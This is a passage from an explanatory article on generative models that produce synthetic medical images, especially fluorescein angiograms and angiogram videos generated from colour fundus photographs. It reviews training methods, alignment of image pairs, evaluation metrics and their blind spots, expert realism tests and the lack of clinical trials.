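# Synthetic medical images and videos: how they are made and what they risk in diagnosis and training

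## What are synthetic medical images, and how are they made?

A synthetic medical image looks like one recorded from a patient by a scanner or camera, but a generative model produced it. A generative model is software that has learned the statistical patterns in a large collection of real images and can produce new images with the same patterns. Even when a synthetic image looks just like a real scan, it is a different kind of evidence. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a study of the scores researchers use to grade such images, places them closer to a simulation or a prediction than to a direct measurement.

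The same kind of software serves three purposes that people often confuse. One is cross-modality synthesis, or image translation, which a hospital may use when it wants a scan that a real patient never had. The model takes a scan the patient did have, such as an MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan of the pelvis, and produces an imitation of a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) of the same pelvis. The imitation can be wrong, because a real CT scan would have shown something definite, and a mistake can affect that patient's treatment.

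A software developer may instead want thousands of chest X-rays that depict no real patient, to train a program that detects pneumonia. No single image can misrepresent a patient, so the developer needs the collection as a whole to resemble real X-rays and the program to work on real people. Adding synthetic images to a real training set is called augmentation, while training only on synthetic images is called synthetic-only training.

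A fabricated scan is one that someone makes or alters to pass off as a real patient's, for example to support an insurance claim or a fraudulent research paper. Evidence about one use of synthetic images is a poor guide to the others. A generator can be good enough to fill out a training set but far too unreliable to replace a patient's own scan. Realism is desirable in both of those uses, but it makes a fabricated scan dangerous.

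The legitimate reasons for wanting synthetic images are mostly practical. Translating one type of scan into another helps patients when the scan they have is less harmful, quicker or cheaper than the one the doctor would prefer, as Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*. In radiotherapy, for example, clinicians can outline a tumour on MRI but still need CT to calculate the radiation dose, so a good enough synthetic CT would spare the patient a scan. Developers of diagnostic software want synthetic images because they run short of real ones. Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, reviewed 164 publications on cancer imaging and describe collections with far more healthy cases than sick ones, tumours that are hard to outline, and hospitals that hold back their scans for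 ethical, legal, technical and financial reasons. The shortage is worst for rare diseases, since few scans of them exist anywhere. Synthetic images might also be shared where patient files cannot, provided that the generator has not stored the scans it was trained on, which can't be assumed.

### Pictures of the back of the eye

A colour fundus photograph is an ordinary colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil without an injection. It shows the retina (the light-sensitive layer), its larger blood vessels, the head of the optic nerve, and any bleeding or deposits. But it is a still picture of the surface and cannot directly show whether blood is reaching a patch of retina or whether a vessel is leaking.

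Fluorescein angiography can show both. Two medical students at Indiana University, Harold Novotny and David Alvis, described it in 1961. *Fluorescein Angiography*, an article in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's online reference, EyeWiki, explains the procedure. A clinician injects the fluorescent dye fluorescein into a vein, usually at the elbow. The camera shines blue light into the eye, the dye absorbs it and gives off yellow-green light, and a filter in front of the sensor lets only that light through. The camera starts recording immediately and may continue for ten minutes.

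Doctors base their diagnosis partly on the order in which structures in the eye light up. In a healthy eye, the dye reaches the choroid, the bed of vessels beneath the retina, after about 8 to 12 seconds and produces a patchy glow. The retinal arteries begin to fill one to three seconds later, then the capillaries, then the veins. Brightness peaks at around 30 seconds. After ten minutes the dye has usually left the retinal vessels, though some structures, such as the optic nerve head, still glow.

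Disease changes this sequence. In leakage, dye escapes from a vessel, and the bright patch grows and blurs at its edges from one frame to the next. Staining also brightens over time, but its edges stay sharp. In pooling, dye fills a closed pocket of fluid, so the patch brightens without getting larger. Dark areas appear where blood fails to arrive (non-perfusion) or where a haemorrhage blocks the light from behind. StatPearls, an online medical reference, advises checking such areas against the clinical findings or the colour photograph. In diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to retinal vessels, an angiogram shows small bulges in the capillaries (microaneurysms) as bright dots, closed capillaries as dark areas, and abnormal new vessels as sources of early leakage. Because several of these distinctions depend on change over time, a single late frame, real or synthetic, may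 not be enough to tell a leak from a stain.

Fluorescein angiography can cause adverse reactions. Published rates vary widely, partly because some studies count every passing symptom. *Myocardial infarction following fluorescein angiography*, a case report with a literature review, gives a range of 0.83% to 21.69% for all adverse reactions. Most of these are nausea, vomiting or irritation at the injection site. *Posterior Chamber Hemorrhage during Fluorescein Angiography* puts severe reactions such as anaphylactic shock and seizures at between 0.007% and 0.02% of cases, and deaths at between one in 49,557 and one in 221,781. *Systemic reaction to and interference with urine protein measurements* cites rates of 0.008% to 0.05% for anaphylactic reactions and says an average Dutch outpatient eye clinic performs about 1,000 angiograms a year. At those rates, such a clinic would see one anaphylactic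 reaction roughly every two to twelve years. Nausea, the time and staff the test requires, and the patients who cannot have the injection are therefore stronger reasons for a dye-free substitute than the risk of death.

Two other eye scans already avoid the dye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures how light reflects from different depths and builds a cross-section of the retina's layers, in which swelling and trapped fluid are easy to see. OCT angiography repeats that scan at the same spot and maps where the signal changes between repeats, which is where blood is moving. It can show closed capillaries, but with no dye in the blood it cannot show leakage directly. Dye angiography is also an imperfect reference. *Optical coherence tomography angiography in uveitis* notes that dye angiography has limited resolution, that bleeding can hide abnormal vessels, and that leaking dye can obscure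 the vessels it came from.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. *A Future Picture* (Remtulla, Samet and colleagues, 2025), a review for eye surgeons, makes the usual comparison of the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to a police officer, each of whom improves because the other does.

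Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The training program first holds the generator fixed, feeds the discriminator a batch of real and generated images, and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that its output moves towards 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. It then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's output for generated images. These steps repeat many thousands of times. In theory, training ends when generated images match real ones so well that the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Osuala and colleagues note that reaching this point in practice remains an open research problem. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few nearly identical images.

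A GAN that starts from random numbers makes images of nobody. To translate one scan into another, the generator also needs the patient's existing scan as an input, and this makes it a conditional GAN. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, gave the version, known as pix2pix, on which much medical work builds. Its adversarial objective is

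$$\mathcal{L}_{cGAN}(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,G(x,z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input image, say a colour fundus photograph, and $y$ is the real target, the angiogram of the same eye. The generator uses $x$ and random noise $z$ to produce the image $G(x,z)$. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that $x$ and $y$ are a real pair. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples and the noise. Training adjusts $D$ to make the whole expression larger and $G$ to make it smaller.

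The discriminator also receives $x$, so it can check whether an image looks like an angiogram of this eye rather than just any angiogram. When Isola and colleagues withheld $x$ from the discriminator on a task that turned maps of labelled objects in street scenes into photographs, the generator produced almost the same photograph whatever the input. Recognition software correctly labelled 22% of the pixels in these photographs, compared with 57% when the discriminator received $x$ and 80% for real photographs.

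They also added a simpler term, with a weight of 100, that measures the average absolute difference between the pixels of the generated image and those of the real target. On its own, this pixel term produces blur, because when several answers are plausible, the safest guess is their average. Together with the adversarial term, it raised the recognition figure to 66%. The generator also learned to ignore the noise $z$, so it produced nearly the same picture each time for a given input. A doctor looking at such an image sees one answer, with no sign of the others that would have fitted the photograph equally well.

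### Paired and unpaired training

The pixel term needs a real target for every input, so pix2pix must be trained on pairs of scans from the same patient, aligned so that each point of the anatomy falls on the same pixel in both. Such pairs are scarce because patients often have only one of the two scans, they move or breathe between scans, and aligning the images afterwards takes a lot of work.

Unpaired training needs only two separate collections of images, such as colour photographs from some patients and angiograms from others. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) showed how to learn from such collections in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, which introduced the cycle-consistent GAN, or CycleGAN. In this example, one generator turns photographs into angiograms, another turns angiograms into photographs, and each kind of image has its own discriminator.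 At each step, the program translates a photograph into an angiogram, and the angiogram discriminator scores the result for realism. The second generator then turns the result back into a photograph, and the program penalises any difference from the original. It does the same in the other direction, starting from an angiogram.

The round trip from photograph to angiogram and back is needed because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, infinitely many mappings would produce a convincing set of target images while matching individual inputs to the wrong outputs. The round trip rules out many of these mappings, though not all. It shows that the original photograph can be recovered from the synthetic angiogram, but not that the angiogram is correct.

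*Bridging the gap between paired and unpaired medical image translation* (Paavilainen, Akram and Kannala, 2021) gives a sense of how much aligned training images help. The study translated MRI into CT for prostate cancer patients, then compared organ outlines before and after with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. A generator trained only to make its output look like real CT, without paired images, scored 0.23 in a low-resolution test. Adding a pixel comparison with an aligned stand-in for CT raised that to 0.73. In the full-resolution comparison, CycleGAN scored 0.80 and pix2pix, which used aligned pairs, scored 0.91. The evaluation set held only ten MRI scans, and the "CT" half of each pair was a commercial product's estimate from the MRI, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between 0.23 and 0.73 is large enough to take seriously.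 CycleGAN and the study's own model also hallucinated patient tables. A hallucination here means a plausible feature that the real scan would not contain, or the loss of one that it would.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model reaches an image by a slower route. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, established the standard recipe. Take a real image, add a known amount of random noise, and train a network to say what noise went in. The loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

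$$L_{simple}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $x_0$ is a real image from the training set, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $t$ is a step number between 1 and $T$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$, and it falls from close to 1 at the start to close to 0 at the end. The expression in the inner brackets is the noisy image. The network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors over all pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average, here over random choices of $t$, $x_0$ and $\epsilon$.

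Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the original image has a weight of less than 1% by the last step, leaving almost pure noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to estimate the noise at each step. It removes a small part of that estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this down to step 1. The training is not adversarial, so developers don't have to keep two competing networks in balance. However, generating one image takes many passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one. For cross-modality synthesis, developers give the network the patient's existing scan as an extra input at every step.

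Running diffusion on large scans takes a lot of computation, so many medical systems use latent diffusion, which has two stages. First, an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, learns a compact code for scans. The diffusion model then works on these codes, without any fine detail lost in compression. Developers usually choose the autoencoder that rebuilds images most accurately and keep it fixed while they train the diffusion model. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, tested this practice by training 27 complete systems on lung CT and 24 on chest X-rays. The most accurate autoencoder did not lead to the best generated images in either group, as measured by FID, the most common score.

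### How researchers score synthetic images

When the real scan exists, the simplest check is to compare the two pixel by pixel. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, does this on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

$L$ is the range of possible brightness values, 255 for an ordinary greyscale image, and MSE is the mean squared error, the squared difference in brightness averaged over all pixels. A higher PSNR is better. *Augmented Intelligence for Multimodal Virtual Biopsy in Breast Cancer* (2025), a study that generates contrast mammograms, quotes a rough scale on which 30 dB is excellent, 27 good, 24 poor and 21 bad.

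Suppose a real angiogram measures 512 by 512 pixels (262,144 in total) and contains one microaneurysm, a dot of 5 by 5 pixels with a brightness of 200 on a background of 80. A synthetic angiogram matches it exactly, except that the dot is missing. The error is 120 at 25 pixels and zero elsewhere, so the MSE is 25 × 120² ÷ 262,144, or about 1.37, and the PSNR is about 46.8 dB, far above "excellent". A second synthetic angiogram keeps the dot but is 10 brightness levels too light throughout, which gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB. The image that lost the only sign of disease therefore scores more than 18 dB higher than the one with a harmless brightness error. With a more realistic background error of 5 levels everywhere, losing the dot lowers the PSNR only from 34.15 to 33.92 dB, a difference too small to notice in a table of results.

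The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows and averages the results, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. It reflects what a viewer notices better than PSNR does, but the averaging dilutes small lesions in the same way. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, only about 225 of the 262,144 window positions touch the missing dot. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all of them, the average would drop by less than 0.001. Both scores also penalise blur too lightly, and PSNR changes with how researchers rescale brightness beforehand. They remain the default. Dohmen and colleagues cite a review of medical image translation in which 84% of the studies that synthesised MRI reported SSIM and 61% reported PSNR.

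Scoring the lesion separately is a partial remedy. *Domain-Adapted Latent Diffusion Models for CT-to-PET Image Translation* (2026) does this for PET, a scan that shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. In PET images, 95% to 98% of the pixels are almost black background, so a model can score well just by reproducing the background. Scores inside the tumour outline show whether the model also reproduced the tumour, but they miss any false tumour it draws elsewhere.

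A synthetic image that depicts no real patient has no original to compare it with, so researchers compare whole collections of real and synthetic images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced one way to do this, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes both collections through a network trained to classify everyday photographs, summarises the network's internal responses to each collection by their mean and spread, and measures the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID means that the collections look more alike on the whole, but any single image can still be wrong. When Deo and colleagues distorted tumour boundaries in brain scans, FID and nearly all the similar scores they tested barely changed. Seyfarth and colleagues introduced known faults into lung CT and chest X-rays in 233 different settings, and no single score detected them all.

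The Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same calculation to video. In *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues used the responses of a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips. They found that two random samples of the same real videos usually score above zero, and that the score depends on sample size, so FVD values are comparable only between samples of equal size. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that FVD rises only slightly when the motion in a video is badly corrupted, as long as the individual frames look good. A synthetic angiogram whose vessels fill in the wrong order could therefore still have a fairly good FVD.

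The remaining scores measure how well an image serves its intended use, called the downstream task. If the task is to outline a tumour or a vessel, researchers outline it on both the synthetic and the real scan and compute the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each with 80 in common score 0.8. If the task is to tell sick patients from healthy ones, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

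These task-based scores come closest to measuring what matters in a clinic, and they can give different results from the other scores. Deo and colleagues ranked three types of generator by FID-like scores and again by how well software could outline structures in the generated images, and the two rankings differed. But a task-based score measures performance on only one task. Dohmen and colleagues warn that an image tuned for one piece of software may contain oddities that don't affect the software but would mislead a doctor.

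## How is a fluorescein angiogram made from a colour photograph of the eye?

Most published systems that turn a photograph of the retina into a synthetic angiogram are conditional GANs modelled on pix2pix. Their developers gather photographs and dye angiograms of the same eyes, align each pair, choose which moment of the dye's passage to imitate, train a generator, and score its output on eyes left out of the training. The image pairs probably matter more than the design of the generator, though papers tend to concentrate on the design.

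Researchers began trying this around 2018. *Generating Fundus Fluorescence Angiography Images from Structure Fundus Images* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2020) describes two early attempts. Florian Schiffers and colleagues used a CycleGAN, which doesn't need matched pairs of photographs and angiograms, and produced images with the general look of an angiogram but without accurate lesions. Álvaro Hervella and colleagues trained on matched pairs, but their 2019 follow-up study still had only 118 for training and testing combined.

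### Collecting and aligning the pairs

The pairs usually come from hospital archives. People have an angiogram because a doctor suspects disease, so these archives contain far more diseased eyes than a screening clinic would see. A public set from Isfahan, Iran, has 59 pairs. The 2024 study *Non-Invasive to Invasive* assembled a paired set covering four diseases. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 3,676 usable cases in *Propagating Structural Guidance*.

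The two images in a pair rarely line up, because the eye moves and the equipment differs. Vessels make good landmarks because they appear in both images and branch differently in every eye. Ma and colleagues' software first outlines the vessels in the photograph and in the angiogram, then thins each outline to a centre line and finds the points where vessels end or fork. It computes a short numerical description of the area around each point and matches points with similar descriptions. It then uses the matches to calculate a single perspective transformation that lays one image over the other.

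Ma and colleagues then discarded every pair in which the two vessel maps overlapped with a Dice score below 0.4. This threshold is lenient: if two maps of a straight vessel differ only by a sideways shift, they pass even when the shift is 60% of the vessel's width. Some leniency is unavoidable because the angiogram shows small vessels that the photograph lacks, so even a perfectly aligned pair scores below 1.

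A shift of a few pixels can do a lot of damage in training. Suppose that a photograph shows exactly where a microaneurysm lies, but that alignment errors scatter its position in the target angiograms by up to five pixels in each direction. If training penalises squared pixel errors, the generator's best output at pixel $p$ is the average over all the possible shifts $\delta$:

$$\hat{y}(p)=\sum_{\delta}P(\delta)\,y(p-\delta)$$

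where $y$ is the correctly aligned angiogram and $P(\delta)$ is the probability of each shift. Say the microaneurysm is a dot of 5 by 5 pixels with a brightness of 200 on a background of 80, and that all 121 whole-pixel shifts are equally likely. The dot then covers its true centre in only 25 of the 121 cases. The generator's best answer is a smudge of 15 by 15 pixels that peaks at a brightness of about 105.

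Misalignment does even more damage with the absolute pixel error used in pix2pix, which favours the median value at each pixel. The dot covers any given pixel at most 21% of the time, so the median is plain background and the lesion disappears. The discriminator penalises blur, but it has learned from the same misaligned pairs, so it will accept a sharp dot several pixels from the right place. If the errors all run in one direction, the generator learns to reproduce the shift as if it were part of the anatomy.

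Tavakkoli, Kamran and colleagues (2020) tried training on unaligned pairs of photographs and angiograms in *A novel deep learning conditional generative adversarial network for producing angiography images*. The generated images preserved the overall brightness, the contrast and the position of the optic disc, but vessels were distorted or missing.

Aligning each photograph closely with its angiogram means losing some data. Li, Kong and colleagues started with 1,450 pairs and kept 1,230. In a later paper, *Synthesizing multi-frame high-resolution fluorescein angiography images from retinal fundus images* (2023), Li, He and colleagues found that alignment cut their images from 768 by 768 pixels to 400 by 400, just over a quarter of the original area.

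### What the generator can see and what it has to guess

Translating the structures that a colour photograph shows directly, such as large vessels and haemorrhages, mostly means changing their shading. Large vessels go from dark to bright, while haemorrhages stay dark.

The finest vessels are harder to reproduce. Noh, Park and Lee (2019), in *Fine-scale vessel extraction in fundus images by registration with fluorescein angiography*, used aligned angiograms to label vessels that ordinary photographs do not show. Leakage and closed capillaries are harder still, because the photograph contains at most indirect signs of them. Li, Kong and colleagues note that early in a disease, a leaking lesion may be invisible in the input image and detectable only with dye.

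A generator can still learn that some visible signs, such as haemorrhages, tend to accompany leakage. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest that it also picks up differences in reflected light too slight for a person to notice, which may well be true of some lesions. But if two patients have indistinguishable photographs and only one of them has a leak, the generator will produce the same angiogram for both, however well it is designed. Ma and colleagues worry that networks base the fluorescence they draw on surface texture instead of the true state of the vessels, so their model also takes OCT scans as input. In their comparison, methods that used only the photograph often missed small leaks.

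In *Deep learning segmentation of non-perfusion area from color fundus images*, Masayoshi, Katada and colleagues (2024) retrained a published generator on images from patients with a blocked branch of the retinal vein. They found that it sometimes obscured even haemorrhages that were visible in the photograph. They suspect that the training images, which mostly showed normal tissue, had biased it towards drawing normal retina. They also used only 38 image pairs, so a larger set might have given better results.

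### Choosing the phase

The same photograph could be paired with a dark early frame or a late frame full of bright leaks, so developers have to decide which phase of the dye's passage the target images should show. If they mix phases, each photograph has several correct angiograms, and the generator tends to produce something in between. The Isfahan set does not record the phase of its angiograms, which Tavakkoli and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

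Li, Kong and colleagues wanted to show leakage, so they chose late angiograms, taken five to six minutes after the dye was injected. Other developers' choices have probably also depended on which images were available. The hospital archive behind *FFA-GPT*, a system that interprets angiograms and answers questions about them, contains 654,343 images. Of these, 57% are venous (one to five minutes), 37% are late (five to ten minutes) and only 6% are arterial (defined there as 30 to 60 seconds). The scarcity of early images is a handicap because they show the vessels filling, which matters for diagnosing blockages.

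Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Staging Performance of Diabetic Retinopathy Based on Fundus Fluorescein Angiography Images*, compared venous, recirculation and late images from real angiograms of 863 eyes. They describe their study as the first to measure systematically how phase affects automatic grading. Some developers of synthetic angiograms avoid choosing a single phase by generating several, or a whole video.

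### Two generators and seventeen pairs

Two papers from 2020, by overlapping teams led from the University of Nevada, Reno, did much to popularise the idea. *Fundus2Angio*, by Kamran, Hossain and colleagues, and a paper by Tavakkoli and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* used the same basic design and the same Isfahan images. Tavakkoli and colleagues described their work as the first in eye care to translate between truly different kinds of image, but the CycleGAN and the paired network of 2018 had already done so.

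The design uses two generators. The coarse generator receives the photograph at 256 by 256 pixels and learns the overall layout, such as the general brightness and the position of the optic disc and macula (the central area of the retina). It passes its internal features to the fine generator, which works at 512 by 512 pixels and adds small vessels, haemorrhages and microaneurysms. Four discriminators assess the results at several resolutions. Those given shrunken images process more of the retina at once and so enforce its global structure, while those given full-resolution images enforce detail.

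Only 17 of the 59 Isfahan pairs were aligned well enough to use. Kamran and colleagues cut 50 random squares from each pair, which made 850 training samples. Tavakkoli and colleagues explain how 500 squares per image and ten kinds of rotation, flipping and recolouring would produce 85,000. But the originals are 576 by 720 pixels and the squares are 512 by 512, so any two squares from one image share at least half their area. All the squares come from the same 17 eyes, so the generator was not trained on any sign of disease that those eyes lacked.

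Fundus2Angio achieved an FID of 30.3, against 48.6 for pix2pix and 42.8 for its higher-resolution successor, pix2pixHD. The test images were squares from 14 photographs, a very small sample for a score that compares whole collections. Tavakkoli and colleagues report the same ranking, with FIDs of 43 for their model, 57 for pix2pixHD and 68 for pix2pix, and SSIM scores of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.50 respectively. The design seems better than its rivals on these images, but neither study shows how it would perform on patients from another hospital.

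### Larger collections and several phases

Li, Kong and colleagues had 1,230 aligned pairs and focused on leakage. They estimated the background of each real angiogram with a broad filter and subtracted it, leaving a map of the bright vessels, optic disc and leaks. They then added a term to the training loss that penalised errors on this map. Without it, SSIM fell from 0.8655 to 0.7887. The full model put leaks in roughly the right place but reproduced their details poorly. The team split the data by eye, so a patient's left eye could be in the training set and the right in the test set. They argue that this is harmless because disease differs between a person's two eyes, but it may have inflated the scores somewhat.

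Li, He and colleagues set out to produce three phases of the angiogram at once, namely transit (when the dye first passes through), recirculation and late. They used images of 252 eyes from 216 patients. The inputs were "structure" images from a Heidelberg confocal system, so they were probably not ordinary colour photographs. One network, built on CycleGAN, learned from unaligned full-size images to produce a rough angiogram with the right overall brightness. A second network learned from small aligned patches. It encoded a patch of the structure image together with the rough angiogram and passed the result to three decoders, one for each phase. Software then blended the patches into a full image. This arrangement avoided the loss of image area in alignment. It also gave the patches a consistent brightness, which they would have lacked if the network had generated each one separately.

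The model reached an SSIM of 0.7126 and a PSNR of 15.77 dB. In the same comparison, an older multi-phase model had a slightly higher SSIM, 0.7194, and a slightly lower PSNR. The newer model's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 41 brightness levels out of 255. That is a poor match, since even 21 dB counts as bad on the rough scale quoted in the contrast-mammogram study. Some of the error may be harmless, because overall brightness varies from one angiogram to the next. The model's failure to capture very small leaks, which Li, He and colleagues acknowledge, is more serious.

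More data seems to help regardless of the algorithm. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Can fluorescein angiography be predicted from color fundus*, enlarged the training set about tenfold without changing the method and found a significant improvement in accuracy. They note that the limited performance of earlier models had raised doubts about whether the approach was viable.

In the largest of these studies, *Translation of color fundus photography into fluorescein angiography using deep learning* (2023), Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN on 51,370 pairs of colour photographs and venous-phase angiograms and 14,644 pairs with late-phase angiograms, from 4,438 patients. The venous pairs average nearly 12 per patient, so they are less varied than the same number of pairs from different patients would be, but still far more varied than the data in any of the earlier work.

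On the internal test set, SSIM was above 0.6. Two clinical experts also rated the synthetic angiograms of 100 eyes, 50 of them from outside the development data. They scored the realism of the whole image, of landmarks such as the vessels and the optic disc, and of lesions on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a real angiogram. Average scores ranged from 1.37 to 2.60, and the experts agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.8.

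Shi and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic angiograms helped software to grade diabetic retinopathy into five classes. They used two public collections of photographs, EyePACS (86,952 images) and Messidor-2 (1,744 images). Adding the synthetic angiogram to the photograph raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.939 on EyePACS and from 0.952 to 0.972 on Messidor-2. For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, the AUROC on Messidor-2 rose from 0.927 to 0.974, which means that the software ranked a healthy eye above a diseased one in 2.6% of comparisons instead of 7.3%.

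An image computed from the photograph could improve on it because the generator was trained on tens of thousands of real angiograms and may bring out faint patterns that the grading software did not learn on its own. Masayoshi and colleagues argue that a GAN obtains no new information about the patient, so its images should help only where the next piece of software extracts features poorly. If they are right, a better grader that used photographs alone might achieve much of the same improvement.

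Shi and colleagues conclude that synthetic angiograms could be added to screening and could replace real ones when a patient cannot have the dye. The grading results support the use in screening. Replacing a real angiogram requires much stronger evidence, because a doctor planning treatment wants to know where this patient's vessels are leaking, and better grading on average does not show that a synthetic image places the leaks correctly.

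### Why the scores are hard to compare

SSIM can rank models within one study, but it is of very little use for comparing results across studies. Tavakkoli and colleagues reported 0.67 in 2020, while the photograph-only methods that Ma and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 0.32 and 0.44. The gap is almost certainly due to differences in the test images and their preparation rather than a decline in the field. On the Isfahan images, pix2pix scored 0.50 when Tavakkoli and colleagues tested it and 0.74 when Li, Kong and colleagues did. It scored 0.78 on the latter group's own hospital images, and 0.43 in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

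In a check that other groups should repeat, Masayoshi and colleagues compared the real angiogram with the colour photograph, only converted to greyscale. The grey photograph scored an SSIM of 0.526, while the synthetic angiogram from their generator, which used the Fundus2Angio design, scored 0.507. The grey photograph also did slightly better on a second measure, which uses a neural network to judge visual similarity. Most of the structures in an angiogram are already visible in the photograph. The dye is injected to show the few that aren't, but these hardly affect the score. The generator had little training data, so the result doesn't show that the method fails, but it does show that a middling SSIM is weak evidence that a synthetic angiogram is good.

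### Can experts tell the difference?

Several of these studies report that eye specialists could not tell synthetic angiograms from real ones. Kamran and colleagues showed experts 40 images, half of them synthetic, without disclosing the proportion. The experts judged 85% of the synthetic images and 80% of the real ones to be real. Because they called most images of both kinds real, their answers gave hardly any information about which were synthetic.

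Tavakkoli and colleagues repeated the test with three experts and 40 images and called the synthetic angiograms "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones. Their statistical test compared the experts' answers with a perfect score, so it shows only that the experts made mistakes, not that they were guessing. In Li, He and colleagues' version, two ophthalmologists looked at 50 images and accepted 76% of the synthetic ones and 88% of the real ones as real, so they may have had a slight ability to tell them apart.

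The better synthetic angiograms look real to experts, at least in small samples. The test asks experts to judge whether a camera could have produced the image, but not whether it matches the patient's actual angiogram. A real angiogram of somebody else would pass this test, but it would be useless for treating the patient.

The difference matters because generators do add false details. When Li, Kong and colleagues ran pix2pix on their data, it drew small vessels and leaks that were not in the real angiograms. Tavakkoli and colleagues warn that this makes it dangerous to use GANs clinically without enough testing. Pix2pix trains on aligned pairs, so its errors count against the Tavakkoli group's argument that such training ensures accurate anatomy. A convincing false leak is arguably worse than a blurred one, since a doctor would be suspicious of the blur. In 2020, Li, Kong and colleagues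 acknowledged that PSNR and SSIM could not show that a synthetic angiogram was reliable enough for physicians, and that they had no better measure.

### Use in clinics

As of late November 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a prospective trial of synthetic angiograms, or of a clinic that relies on them in routine care. A trial may still exist, since one that is registered but has not yet reported results would be easy to miss. The studies described above all used existing images, and none followed patients whose doctors had used a synthetic angiogram to make a decision.

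Much of AI for eye disease has the same problem. Yesil (2026), in *Ophthalmic AI Fails the Clinical Trial Test*, summarises a review of 270 studies from 2015 to 2026 that found a severe lack of real-world validation behind the reported accuracy. However, Remtulla and colleagues report that in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a neural network that detects diabetic retinopathy directly from photographs, with a sensitivity of 92% to 93%. Anyone who wants to sell synthetic angiograms as a screening aid will have to show that the angiograms add something to what such software can already detect from the same photograph.

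## How are synthetic medical videos made, and how realistic are they?

An angiogram records dye in motion, so even a realistic synthetic frame omits part of what a doctor reads. The order in which vessels fill shows where blood flow is delayed. If one branch of an artery is still dark when its neighbours are bright, it may have a blockage. Doctors use later frames to tell a leak, which grows, from a stain, which stays the same size. A window defect is a gap in the pigment layer behind the retina. The glow of the choroid shows through it early on and then fades, as EyeWiki explains.

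van Rijn, Pulvirenti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Last Frame*, measured how much these changes help grading software. They took 1,877 real examinations of 997 patients, with a median of 12 frames each, and trained software to sort them into leakage, pooling, staining, window defect or none of these. With only the last frame, the software reached an AUROC of 0.82. With up to 12 frames from across the examination, it reached 0.87. Extra frames alone did not help, because averaging the frames' features without regard to order left the AUROC at 0.82. A network that processes the frames in sequence raised it to 0.84, and another layer that gives more weight to informative frames brought it to 0.87. The team credits the whole gain to timing, but some of it could come from picking out good frames.

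For leakage, the AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.89. It rose more for pooling (0.76 to 0.83) and window defects (0.78 to 0.85), though the test set had only 29 examinations with pooling and 19 with window defects. A synthetic video could therefore add moderately to a good late-phase image if its motion matches how the dye would have moved in that patient.

### Fundus2Video: a video from one photograph

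*Fundus2Video*, presented in 2024 at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, was the first system to generate a moving angiogram from a colour photograph. Zhang, Huang and colleagues adapted pix2pixHD, the GAN for high-resolution images, to produce video one frame at a time. The generator makes each frame from the photograph and the frames it has already generated. This saves memory because the program never has to process the whole video at once.

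Generating each frame from earlier ones can carry mistakes forward, since a false leak in the fourth frame becomes part of the input for the fifth. To make the generator less sensitive to its own errors, Zhang and colleagues trained it on a random mixture of real and generated earlier frames. They also averaged frames in groups of three to prevent sudden jumps. Averaging suits a leak that grows over minutes, but it probably blurs the filling of the arteries, which takes seconds.

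The basic generator made smooth videos but drew lesions badly, so Zhang and colleagues added a mask of the areas that change most. For each real angiogram in the training set, the program compares the first and last frames and marks the pixels whose brightness differs by more than a set threshold of 45. Leaks change a lot between early and late frames, so they fall inside the mask without anyone outlining them by hand.

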